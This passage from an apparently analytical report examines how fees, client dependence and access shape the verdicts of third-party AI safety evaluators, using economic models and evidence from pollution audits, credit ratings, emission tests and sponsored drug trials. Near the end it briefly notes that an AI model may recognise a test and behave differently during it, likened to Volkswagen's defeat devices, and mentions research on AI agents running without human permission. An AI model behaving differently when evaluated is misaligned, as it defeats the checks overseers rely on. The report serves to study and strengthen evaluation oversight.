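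*G* ≤ *p*·[δ/(1 − δ)]·π

If an evaluator makes a profit of $1 million a year and has a discount factor of 0.9, its future business is worth $9 million. With a 10% chance of exposure, a false pass costs it $0.9 million on average, so an evaluator that cares only about money will give one for any larger gain. Many evaluators also care about other things, but the formula measures the financial pressure on them.

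An evaluator that shades its verdict is exposed only if the model causes visible harm, someone traces the harm to a danger the evaluator should have reported, and the public hears about it. If one dangerous model in five causes visible harm and investigators trace half of those cases, the chance of exposure is 10%. If only one in fifty causes visible harm, the chance is 1%. The threat of exposure also deters less when harm comes late, because the evaluator keeps earning in the meantime.

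| Situation | Largest gain the evaluator would refuse |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of exposure | $900,000 |
| 1% chance of exposure | $90,000 |
| 10% chance, exposure five years later | $531,000 |
| 1% chance, exposure five years later | $53,000 |
| 10% chance, evaluator has an even chance of closing each year | $82,000 |

The last row matters for young organisations with uncertain funding. In *Credit Rating Industry*, a survey of research on rating agencies, Jeon and Lovo (2013) describe a related problem from their own work. A new agency that must build a reputation within a fixed time to survive can't credibly promise truthful ratings, so its ratings reveal little and the public never learns how good its information is.

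Strausz works out when reputation keeps a certifier honest, assuming customers always discover a false certificate. In the earlier example, products are worth 0 to 100 and the certifier reveals exact values for a fee of 25. Honest work earns it an average of 12.5 per period. The seller of a worthless product can get 25 without a certificate, so would pay up to 75 for one that falsely values the product at 100. If the certifier receives the full bribe, honesty pays only if its future business is worth at least six periods' profit, which requires a discount factor of at least about 0.857.

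A fee above the most profitable one can make honesty easier to sustain. At a fee of 29, fewer sellers buy certificates, so uncertified products are better on average and sell for 29. The largest bribe falls to 71, while the certifier's honest profit hardly changes, so a discount factor of about 0.854 is now enough to sustain honesty. A very low fee makes honesty harder to sustain, because an evaluator that earns almost nothing from honest work has little to lose.

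When two certifiers split a market, each has half as much future business to lose by taking a bribe, but a single client can still offer as large a bribe as before. Strausz therefore expects honest certification to tend towards monopoly. Bizzotto similarly finds that competing rating agencies don't get the full benefit of a reputation for honesty.

An outside evaluator can be more believable than developers who vouch for themselves, because a false pass for one client puts its business with all the others at risk. In Strausz's model, ten sellers who take turns bringing a product to market each need a discount factor of at least 0.96 to sustain a reputation for honesty, while a single outside certifier needs at least 0.854.

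### A client too large to lose

Strausz's certifier risks nothing by giving an honest bad verdict. An evaluator with repeat clients does, because a developer whose model fails can take its business elsewhere. Suppose one developer supplies a share *s* of the evaluator's yearly profit and will leave for good after a fail. An honest fail then costs the evaluator *s*·[δ/(1 − δ)]·π, and a false pass costs it *p*·[δ/(1 − δ)]·π on average. The common factors cancel, so the false pass pays whenever

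*s* > *p*

In the first example, losing a client that supplies 60% of the profit would cost the evaluator $5.4 million, six times the expected cost of exposure. Having more clients or a higher chance of exposure would reduce the incentive to shade the verdict. Growing or caring more about the future wouldn't help, because either change raises both losses in the same proportion. With a 10% chance of exposure, 20 equal clients would be enough to keep the evaluator honest. With a 1% chance, it would need at least 100, but there are only a handful of large AI developers. An evaluator that charges nothing may face a similar threat if the developer can withdraw its access.

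The threat of losing a developer's business is weaker if leaving would be awkward for the developer. If there is only a one-in-four chance that the developer will leave, and a 10% chance that a false pass will be exposed, the developer must provide more than 40% of the evaluator's income before a false pass pays. A developer may hesitate to change evaluators straight after a fail if customers would notice, so publishing every appointment and dismissal would protect evaluators somewhat.

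Extra work for the same client makes the problem much worse. After the Enron scandal, the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 required accounting firms to separate auditing from consulting. Strausz doubts that this helps, because an auditor without consulting income has less to lose if its reputation is ruined. But the law looks justified when the consulting is for a company that the auditor also checks. An evaluator with 20 equal clients and a yearly profit of $1 million loses $0.45 million if one client leaves. If that client also buys consulting that earns the evaluator $1 million a year in profit, the expected cost of exposure doubles to $1.8 million, but the cost of losing the client rises to $9.45 million. Strausz's objection is stronger when the consulting is for companies that the evaluator doesn't test.

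Even a well-earned reputation for honesty may not last. *Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models a rating agency whose public doesn't know whether it is committed to the truth or merely opportunistic. A project with a low rating doesn't go ahead and brings the agency no fee. According to Jeon and Lovo, if ratings are a major source of income, an opportunistic agency in this model becomes lax once its reputation is strong enough. As its reputation grows, so does the fee it can charge for a high rating, and eventually it earns more by giving undeserved high ratings than by staying honest.

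A strong reputation also limits the damage the first time an evaluator is caught passing a dangerous model, because readers may put it down to bad luck. In the earlier examples, the honest evaluator passes 10% of dangerous models and the one that shades its verdicts passes 55%. If readers first thought an evaluator was equally likely to be either, one exposed false pass would leave them 15% sure that it is honest. If they were 95% sure of its honesty at first, they would still be 78% sure.

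### Shopping for the best verdict

Published verdicts can mislead even when no evaluator has shaded them. Rating agencies commonly tell a bond issuer privately what rating to expect, and the issuer then decides whether to pay to have it published. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modelled this practice in 2009. In their model, as Jeon and Lovo describe it, every agency reports truthfully, but published ratings are still too high because issuers publish the most favourable one.

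Suppose a model's true safety score is 50, and each honest evaluator independently scores it 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability. A single evaluator's score is right on average. If the developer consults two evaluators and publishes the higher score, readers see 60 three times out of four, and 55 on average. The average rises to 57.5 with three evaluators and 59.4 with five. Evaluators have more room to disagree about complex products. If each evaluator were off by 20 points, the highest of three scores would average 65.

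Readers who know that the developer consulted three evaluators can correct for the bias by subtracting 7.5 from the average published score. If they don't know the number, they have to guess, and they will discount the score of a developer that consulted only one as much as any other developer's. That developer then has little reason not to shop around for a favorable evaluator too.

Some readers have little reason to correct for the bias. In *The credit ratings game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro consider naïve investors, who pay more for a highly rated bond however inaccurate the rating is. Jeon and Lovo think regulation best explains this behaviour, since it allows some institutions to buy only bonds with a high enough rating. AI customers could end up in the same position if a law let them use any model that had a pass from one approved evaluator. They would need the pass and might not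 care how the developer got it.

Competition among evaluators is likely to help an audience that sees every verdict and to hurt one that sees only the verdicts the developer selects. Lizzeri finds that competing certifiers may reveal everything they learn, while a monopolist would reveal very little. But each new evaluator makes it easier for a developer to shop for a favorable verdict, and leaves every evaluator with less future business to protect.

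### Whether the developer or the customer should pay

Evaluators might have less reason to please developers if customers paid them instead, but few customers would. Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began charging bond issuers instead, and Jeon and Lovo explain that this was partly because fast photocopiers let investors read the ratings without subscribing. A verdict on an AI model is even easier to share, so most customers could get it from someone who had already bought it.

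Stahl and Strausz argue that sellers should usually pay even if buyers are willing to. In their model, the seller knows whether its product is good or bad, and the certifier always reports the truth. When sellers pay, only those with good products buy certificates, so buyers also learn something from a missing certificate. When buyers pay, sellers of good products ask a high price and some sellers of bad ones copy them. Buyers then test some products and buy others untested, so they sometimes pay a high price for a bad one. Buyers learn nothing from a missing certificate in this case, because the seller didn't choose to go without one.

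An evaluator paid by customers also profits from their doubts. Suppose a safe model is worth 100 to a customer and a dangerous one would lose it 100. A customer who is 95% sure that a model is safe would pay at most 5 for a perfect test, while one who thinks safety and danger are equally likely would pay up to 50. In Stahl and Strausz's model, the certifier therefore sets its price to keep buyers as uncertain as possible. It makes less profit this way than it would if sellers paid, so Stahl and Strausz see no need for a regulator to push certifiers towards seller payment.

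Their case has limits that matter for AI. They find that customer payment may be better for society if a subsidy keeps the price of testing below its cost. They also set capture aside, partly because the seller of a bad product would like to bribe the certifier whoever pays the fee, while a buyer might bribe it for a worse verdict to get a lower price. That is a fair point about bribes, but a developer can also threaten to leave, and that threat works only if the developer supplies the evaluator's income. As a compromise, the developer could pay while somebody else chooses the evaluator and decides whether to keep it. The developer's decision to seek a verdict could still be informative, and the evaluator would no longer lose a client by giving an honest fail.

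Neither form of payment guarantees that the evaluator tests the same product customers get. Stahl and Strausz mention Stiftung Warentest, a state-subsidised German organisation that tests consumer products. It used to order samples from producers, but began buying them in shops after discovering that a producer had manipulated its samples. An evaluator can likewise access a public AI model as a customer would, but it has to rely on the developer for an unreleased one.

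### Evaluators that gain from alarm

Some evaluators gain from a failing verdict. A security firm may hope to sell the repairs, and a nonprofit may attract donors and press coverage with a frightening result. In Tirole's model, rewarding the supervisor for proof of danger is safe only because the supervisor can't forge evidence. An evaluator of an AI system may be able to do something close to forgery by changing its prompts until the system gives a bad answer.

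Hidden retries can also bias a verdict towards failure. If an evaluator repeats the honest test up to ten times, independently and in secret, and reports a fail as soon as it gets one, about 65% of safe models and nearly all dangerous ones will fail. A reported fail then raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to only 28%, whereas an honest fail would raise it to 69%.

Concern for its reputation can also make an evaluator too severe. If it wrongly passes a model, later harm may expose the mistake, but if it wrongly fails one, the developer may never release the model, and nobody will learn that it was safe. Suppose the evaluator would lose $9 million if someone exposed a false pass, the chance of exposure is 10%, and a fail would cost it only $10,000 in trouble with the client. A model that passes the honest test still has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous, so reporting a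 pass carries an expected loss of about $24,000, and the evaluator does better to report a fail. It would then fail every model, and its verdicts would not help anyone distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

Mariano (2008) finds that concern for reputation can make rating agencies too harsh or too lenient, even without a conflict of interest. An agency with no competitors may give too many bad ratings to projects that look good on its evidence, while competing agencies may be bolder and give too many good ratings to projects that look bad. *Market Power and Reputational Concerns in the Ratings Industry*, a later version of this work, adds that a monopolist with noisy private information may ignore it and repeat what the public already believes.

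An evaluator that only wants its verdict to turn out right could withhold warnings about AI models that most people think are safe. When 20% of models are dangerous, one that fails the honest test is probably dangerous, so the evaluator reports the fail. When only 5% are dangerous, a model that fails has just a 32% chance of being dangerous, so the evaluator passes it and never reports a fail. The evaluator would be more useful if it reported both the test result and its estimate of the danger, instead of only a pass or fail.

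Outsiders can correct a false alarm more easily than a false pass. A pass means that a search found nothing, and checking it requires repeating the search. If an evaluator instead reports a problem and publishes the prompts that made the model misbehave, the developer and others can run them to see whether the problem is real and whether it matters. But when the finding concerns biological weapons, the evaluator may have good reason to keep the prompts secret, and readers then have to judge the warning by what they know of the evaluator's motives.

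## Experiments and records from other industries

The economic models predict that an evaluator with a stake in the verdict will be tempted to bias it, but they don't predict how often evaluators give in. AI has produced too few comparable cases to measure this. Other industries have better records, and in one of them researchers ran a randomised experiment on evaluators doing their ordinary jobs.

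### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. An audit team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

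*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audit system produced unreliable information. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At the prices plants paid, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

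The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this kind of audit. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. In the reformed system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept their choice. The auditor's fee came from a central pool and was a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

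Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. Auditors there did not expect this, and the results did not affect their pay. Duflo and colleagues could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems.

For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit and put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The repeat readings put only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. The auditors had evidently made up figures that were low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention.

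Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported 85% of readings within the limit, when the true figure was 56%. The reform cut this gap of 29 percentage points by about four fifths. From these figures one can estimate how much a clean reading was worth as evidence, if one assumes that auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal:

| Last audit season of the experiment | Old system | Reformed system |
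|---|---|---|
| Repeat readings within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Share of over-limit readings that auditors reported as within it | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit was really over it | 34% | 8% |

A clean reading lowered the chance that the plant was over the limit from 44% to only 34% under the old system, but from 38% to 8% under the reform. The two groups of auditors happen to be close to the shading and honest evaluators in the earlier examples, which passed 55% and 10% of dangerous models. The assumption that an evaluator hides half of its fails is therefore plausible.

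The reform changed how existing audit firms reported, rather than bringing in more honest people. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and reformed systems. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems, the readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system.

The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of it was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator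 punishes plants, since it seldom threatens closure or cuts off power when a plant is slightly over the limit but does so more than 70% of the time when a plant exceeds the limit tenfold. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

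The regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditors, so neither the auditors nor the officials have any say in who audits which plant.

### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues applied all the changes to every plant in the reformed system, so comparing plants can't show what random assignment or repeat readings would have done alone. The study's 473 plants were too few to test each change separately.

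They also doubt that each part would have worked by itself. If auditors had received a higher fee but nobody had checked their readings, they could have kept the extra money, or given some of it back to the plant, and gone on inventing figures. If the colleges had checked readings but plants had chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have brought in work. If the researchers had assigned auditors at random but kept the old fee, it would not have covered the cost of measuring.

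The bonuses began only in the second year, and reported pollution at the reformed plants then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, after falling through the first year. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, but anything else that changed at those plants at the same time could have caused the jump. Tentative evidence suggests that the repeat readings mattered too. Auditors at plants under the old system reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked their work, presumably because they realised they could be checked again.

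Only some parts of the package concerned independence. Random assignment and payment from the pool removed the plant's power over the auditor. The repeat readings and bonuses gave the auditor a new incentive to be accurate. The higher fee paid for work that many auditors had been skipping, since even an auditor with no reason to please the plant might invent a reading to save the laboratory bill. The experiment therefore shows that an evaluator's terms of employment can change its verdicts a great deal, but not that independence alone would have done so.

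The reforms did not end false reporting either. Auditors in the reformed system still placed 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

### Who pays for bond ratings

A change in who paid for credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but its competitor Standard & Poor's (S&P) didn't switch from charging investors to charging issuers until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before the switch, S&P rated bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the two no longer differed. A general change in the bond market can't easily explain this result, because it should have moved Moody's ratings too.

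S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, enough to lower the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and save an issuer $51,000 a year. Jiang and colleagues found the rise only in bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if S&P wanted to please its most important clients.

But higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. A company that pays an agency also has a contract with it and may tell it more. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switch and finds that when agencies paid by issuers were more optimistic, the companies they rated went on to earn higher profits. These agencies also began to predict default earlier and more accurately, relative to agencies paid by investors. Sam Bonsall, who wrote the paper, later told Penn State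 that agencies act responsibly "because they have a reputation to maintain".

Both findings may be right. S&P may have been too harsh on sound companies when it knew less about them, and payment by issuers may have given it both better information and a reason to be generous. The increase was concentrated in bonds with higher fees, which looks more like favouritism, though issuers with more at stake also have more reason to supply information. AI evaluators face the same difficulty whenever the developer that pays them, or invites them in, also gives them access to its systems.

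Comparisons between issuer-paid rating agencies and Egan-Jones, which investors pay, don't show a clear advantage for either arrangement. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou) finds that S&P, which issuers now pay, is stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch, also paid by issuers, is more lenient and no more accurate. Investors can have their own reasons to want generous ratings. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) finds that Egan-Jones tends to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want these bonds but would have to hold more capital against them if the rating were lower.

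An evaluator's owners can influence it, as can those who pay its fees. From 2001 to 2010, two shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to the bonds of companies in which these shareholders had important investments. The difference grew with the size of the investment and the time the shareholder had held it. The researchers checked whether Moody's ratings were better informed and found that this did not explain the difference.

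### Car emission tests under competition

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions. It also fixes the price of the test, at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so garages can attract customers by being lenient but not by charging less. The test brings in little money, but a loyal customer's repairs can be worth thousands of dollars a year, and a driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

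*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million computer-based car tests that 11,423 garages and other facilities carried out between 2007 and 2010. Each additional facility within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra rival meant that roughly one in 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until there were about six rivals.

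Bennett and colleagues did not decide where garages opened, so areas with many garages might differ from areas with few in other ways. To check, they looked at facilities that test only the vehicles of their own fleet, such as those of a city or a telephone company. These facilities have no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when many garages were nearby. The effect was also concentrated in cars built before 2001 and almost disappeared in newer ones. The rules let the older cars take the test with more of their self-checks incomplete, which makes it easier for a mechanic to hide a fault by erasing its code. Together these comparisons are strong evidence that garages were competing for customers by passing faulty cars.

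New garages responded to competition more strongly than established ones. Because three quarters of new garages closed within two years, few could afford to turn customers away. This is consistent with the theory that young evaluators with uncertain funding gain the least from protecting a reputation.

New York State inspected its garages nearly 7,000 times in 2010, sometimes undercover, and revoked 66 licences. It combined a fixed fee, licensing and spot checks, much as Gujarat's reform did, but it let customers choose their tester, and some garages were still lenient. This doesn't show how strict the garages would have been without this supervision. Competition explains only a small part of the cheating in this industry. Earlier studies, mostly of an older type of test, estimated that between 20% and 50% of cars that should fail pass by fraud.

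### Sponsored medical research

Medicine has the largest record of evidence produced by interested parties. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical research, combined 75 papers comparing studies sponsored by drug and device makers with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

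Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 in 100 other studies found that the product worked, about 76 in 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The evidence on harmful side effects was too limited to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

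None of this proves that sponsors distorted the results. Companies may pay mostly for trials of drugs they already expect to succeed, just as a developer that knows its model's weaknesses can choose which test to take. But sponsored studies looked no worse on the usual measures of method, which is more troubling for anyone who relies on quality checks. They even did better on blinding, which means hiding from patients and doctors who is getting which treatment. Cochrane concludes that these standard checks can't explain the industry bias. For instance, a company could run a trial with flawless methods but test its drug against a weak rival.

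Sponsored studies were also less likely than others to reach conclusions that agreed with their own results, with a ratio of 0.83. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal experiments on a class of heart drug, reports a larger measured benefit in the studies without industry sponsorship. Yet 18 of the 19 sponsored studies drew conclusions favourable to the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others. With so few studies, the difference in conclusions could be due to chance, but a reader who looked only at the conclusions would have got the opposite impression from one who looked at the data.

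Involving other funders may make a trial slightly less likely to favour its industry sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examines 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those that also had other funders. Publishing a protocol does not correct a design that favours the sponsor, and trials that made their full protocol available were no less likely to have favourable results: 90% did, against 84% of the rest, a difference that may be due to chance.

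### Bias that evaluators do not notice

An auditor in Gujarat who never took a sample knew the reported figure was invented. Evaluators can also be biased without knowing it. Duflo and colleagues cite the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave participants information about the value of a company and had some of them act as auditor for the buyer or the seller. The auditors reported a value publicly and also gave a private estimate, which the experimenters rewarded for accuracy. Even the private estimates favoured the side the auditors had worked for. The auditors had nothing to gain by distorting these estimates, so they seem to have believed them.

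Unlike bribery, a sincere bias of this kind mostly affects borderline cases, where an audience most needs an evaluator's judgement. Suppose an evaluator fails any model that it thinks is more likely than not to be dangerous, and that working closely with the developer leads it to sincerely halve its estimate of the odds of danger. If the evidence supports a 90% chance of danger, the evaluator estimates 82% and still fails the model. If the evidence supports 60%, it estimates 43% and passes the model.

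This bias is also hard to deter. Penalties for false reports have little effect on evaluators who believe their reports are true, and a bonus for accuracy did not remove the bias in the experiment. Evaluators who are asked whether they felt any pressure will honestly say no. Assigning them at random would stop them from worrying about being rehired, but they might still come to identify with the client during the work.

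The Gujarat results are evidence against taking the pessimistic view too far, because the same audit firms changed their reports when their incentives changed. But pollution readings leave little room for interpretation, so an auditor who decides to measure honestly will usually get the right number. An evaluator weighing a developer's argument that its model is unlikely to sabotage anything can much more easily make an honest mistake. Nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's on such judgements.

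### What disclosing a conflict does

The easiest remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it, so that readers can discount the verdict. But disclosure can also change how the evaluator behaves.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with the help of an adviser who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Advisers who wanted high estimates inflated their advice even more when the experimenters disclosed this interest. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and made worse estimates than those who were not told of the interest. Cain and his co-authors suggest that the advisers exaggerated to make up for the expected discount, and that they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

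The example with 1,000 models shows how this might work for safety tests. An evaluator that turns half of its fails into passes lets 110 of the 200 dangerous models through. If it feels free to turn three quarters of its fails into passes after disclosing its fee, it lets 155 through, and a model that passes has a 16.6% chance of being dangerous. A reader who learns of the fee but assumes the evaluator still turns only half of its fails into passes will estimate 12.6%. That reader is less misled than one who trusts the evaluator completely and estimates 2.7%, but disclosure has made the evaluator's verdicts less informative.

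Later work found a more encouraging effect of disclosure. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, a choice the advisers in the coin experiment did not have. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to refuse it. An AI evaluator can turn down a consulting contract that would look bad if disclosed, but it can hardly avoid depending on the developer for access.

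Readers may also discount industry-funded evidence too indiscriminately. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent 269 American physicians summaries of invented drug trials, varying each trial's rigour and funding source. The physicians were more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial, so they did notice quality. But the odds that they would prescribe it were about half as high when industry had funded the trial as when the US National Institutes of Health had. This discount was about the same for rigorous trials as for weak ones.

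Discounting a rigorous trial because a company paid for it looks unfair to the company and weakens its reason to fund one. But Cochrane's review suggests that the physicians were not simply prejudiced. If sponsored studies look as sound as others on the standard checks and still favour the sponsor more often, a reader who sees only a summary has some reason to discount even a trial that looks rigorous. The right size of the discount depends on why sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often, which can't be determined from the review.

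Bond investors, who lose money when they misjudge a rating, also seem to discount ratings that the issuer paid for. Badoer, Demiroglu and James find in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that investors demand higher interest when an agency paid by the issuer rates a bond more favourably than one paid by investors. The paper discloses that one of the three had worked for S&P as a paid expert in lawsuits, but this is no reason to doubt the finding, which is unwelcome to agencies that, like S&P, are paid by issuers. The investors could vary the discount from bond to bond because they had a second rating from an agency with different incentives. An audience that learns only that a developer paid for a test has no second verdict to compare with the first.

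### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat reform depended on a second team being able to use the same equipment to check, at least roughly, the concentration of particles a chimney emits. A model's danger often can't be measured this way, and even a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk was low.

Some parts of a safety evaluation are easier to check than others. A second team can try a reported jailbreak, or run the same questions on the same version of the model and compare the scores. This works best when the evaluator reports facts that another team can reproduce. If an evaluator has studied a developer's evidence and judged the risk to be very low, a second evaluator can only form another judgement.

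Paying evaluators for agreeing with that second judgement could do harm. When danger is rare, an evaluator paid this way would report its fails as passes, just like the evaluator that only wants its verdict to turn out right. If 5% of models are dangerous, a second honest test would confirm only about 36% of fails. Gujarat's bonus avoided this problem because violations were common and the repeat readings were close to the true values.

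Repeat checks also expose dishonesty much faster when there are many results to check. A Gujarat audit team with the maximum of 15 plants might report about 360 readings a year, from eight pollutants and three visits. If the team hid violations at the rate typical of the old system and the colleges repeated 20% of its readings, the colleges would find about 20 false ones a year. If the shading AI evaluator gave ten verdicts a year and 20% of models were dangerous, rechecking 20% of its verdicts would expose it about once every four and a half years, even if every recheck revealed the truth. Rechecking AI evaluations is also far more expensive. Collecting and analysing the samples for an audit in Gujarat cost about $400, while METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI used computing worth about $400,000.

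Random assignment needs a supply of evaluators who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and any certified team could measure a plant's waste water with a day's visit. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier AI model, and they need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than one year may be better where an auditor must put effort into getting to know a client, as in financial auditing. Longer assignments would suit AI evaluation for the same reason, but they would also give evaluators more time to grow attached to the people they evaluate.

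Even a fully independent evaluator can get a wrong result if the thing it tests behaves differently during the test. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming and could have run their filters only on those days, which is one reason the repeat visits were unannounced. Volkswagen did something similar on a large scale. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, the company fitted cars with devices that changed how they ran when they appeared to be in a laboratory test, so measurements outside the laboratory were far more reliable. An AI model may recognise a test even if nobody designed it to. Unannounced checks of a model in ordinary use might reveal what a scheduled evaluation misses, but the evaluator would need access to records of that use.

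Gujarat's plants also had reason to respond to honest audits because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity. More truthful verdicts on AI models would help customers and investors even where no regulator can stop a release, but a developer that can ignore a failing verdict has much less reason to make its model safer.

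## Who pays AI evaluators and what other ties they have

OpenAI offers to compensate every outside evaluator of its models with money, free use of the models, or both. OpenAI says that some decline and that compensation never depends on the results. METR refuses the money but accepts free use, while Apollo Research usually charges the market rate. Other evaluators rely on donations, government budgets or venture capital.

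### Fees from developers

A fixed fee removes the reward for a pass within one contract, but the evaluator may still hope for another contract. By the earlier reasoning, an evaluator gains financially from shading a verdict in the developer's favor when the developer's share of its income exceeds the chance of exposure. Readers would need to know that share, but they may not be able to find out. OpenAI's published sample contract terms make the agreement's terms confidential, so an evaluator that signed them would probably need OpenAI's consent to reveal its fee.

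Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends charging for evaluations. Apollo wants evaluation to become more like larger, established industries and thinks this requires fair pay. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Relying on donations had also been hard. At the end of 2024, Apollo was still seeking regular seven-figure commitments from philanthropists, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024).

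Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators. CNBC (2026) reported in October that Anthropic justified this by the urgency of the work, and that it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also does separate business with Anthropic, promoting its AI tools to other companies. NPR found that neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release. The researchers' public letter of September 2026 would rule out an evaluator with significant other business of this kind. Evaluation fees from one developer are probably a small part of Accenture's income, and it has plenty of other business to protect. But selling Anthropic's tools could become worth far more to Accenture than testing them, and a harsh verdict would put both sources of income at risk.

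### What remains when an evaluator refuses fees

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies and does not take donations from employees of the leading ones. However, it does use "significant free tokens". Tokens are the word fragments by which companies measure and charge for the use of a model. The free tokens subsidise METR's own research and engineering as well as its evaluations.

METR could buy much of this with enough donations. A full year of computing at the rate of the Hugging Face investigation would cost about $24 million. Access to unreleased models is harder to replace, because developers don't sell it to the public. Twelve of the 15 model evaluation reports that METR lists were done in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

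In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human permission. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that the need for good working relationships with the companies influenced both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. It let companies withdraw silently and set a fairly high bar for contesting their redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

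METR's admission is the best evidence available that an unpaid evaluator still has a stake, because METR had no reason to invent something that weakens its own report. The effects it describes are on marginal decisions, where one would expect a mild bias to act, but METR can only report the effects it noticed.

The earlier formula for losing a client also applies to losing access. If the four companies matter equally to METR, it would lose a quarter of its access if one shut it out. If a false pass has a 10% chance of being exposed, the evaluator gains by giving one when a fail is certain to get it shut out, but not when a fail has only a 25% chance of doing so.

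Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". That seems to overstate their power over METR since September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised to admit outside evaluators, and either would attract attention if it dropped METR, the best-known one, after an unfavorable report. Small, little-known evaluators don't have this protection.

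An evaluator that refuses fees doesn't depend on the developer for money, but it still needs access to the developer's models. One that charges fees usually needs both.

### Donors and governments

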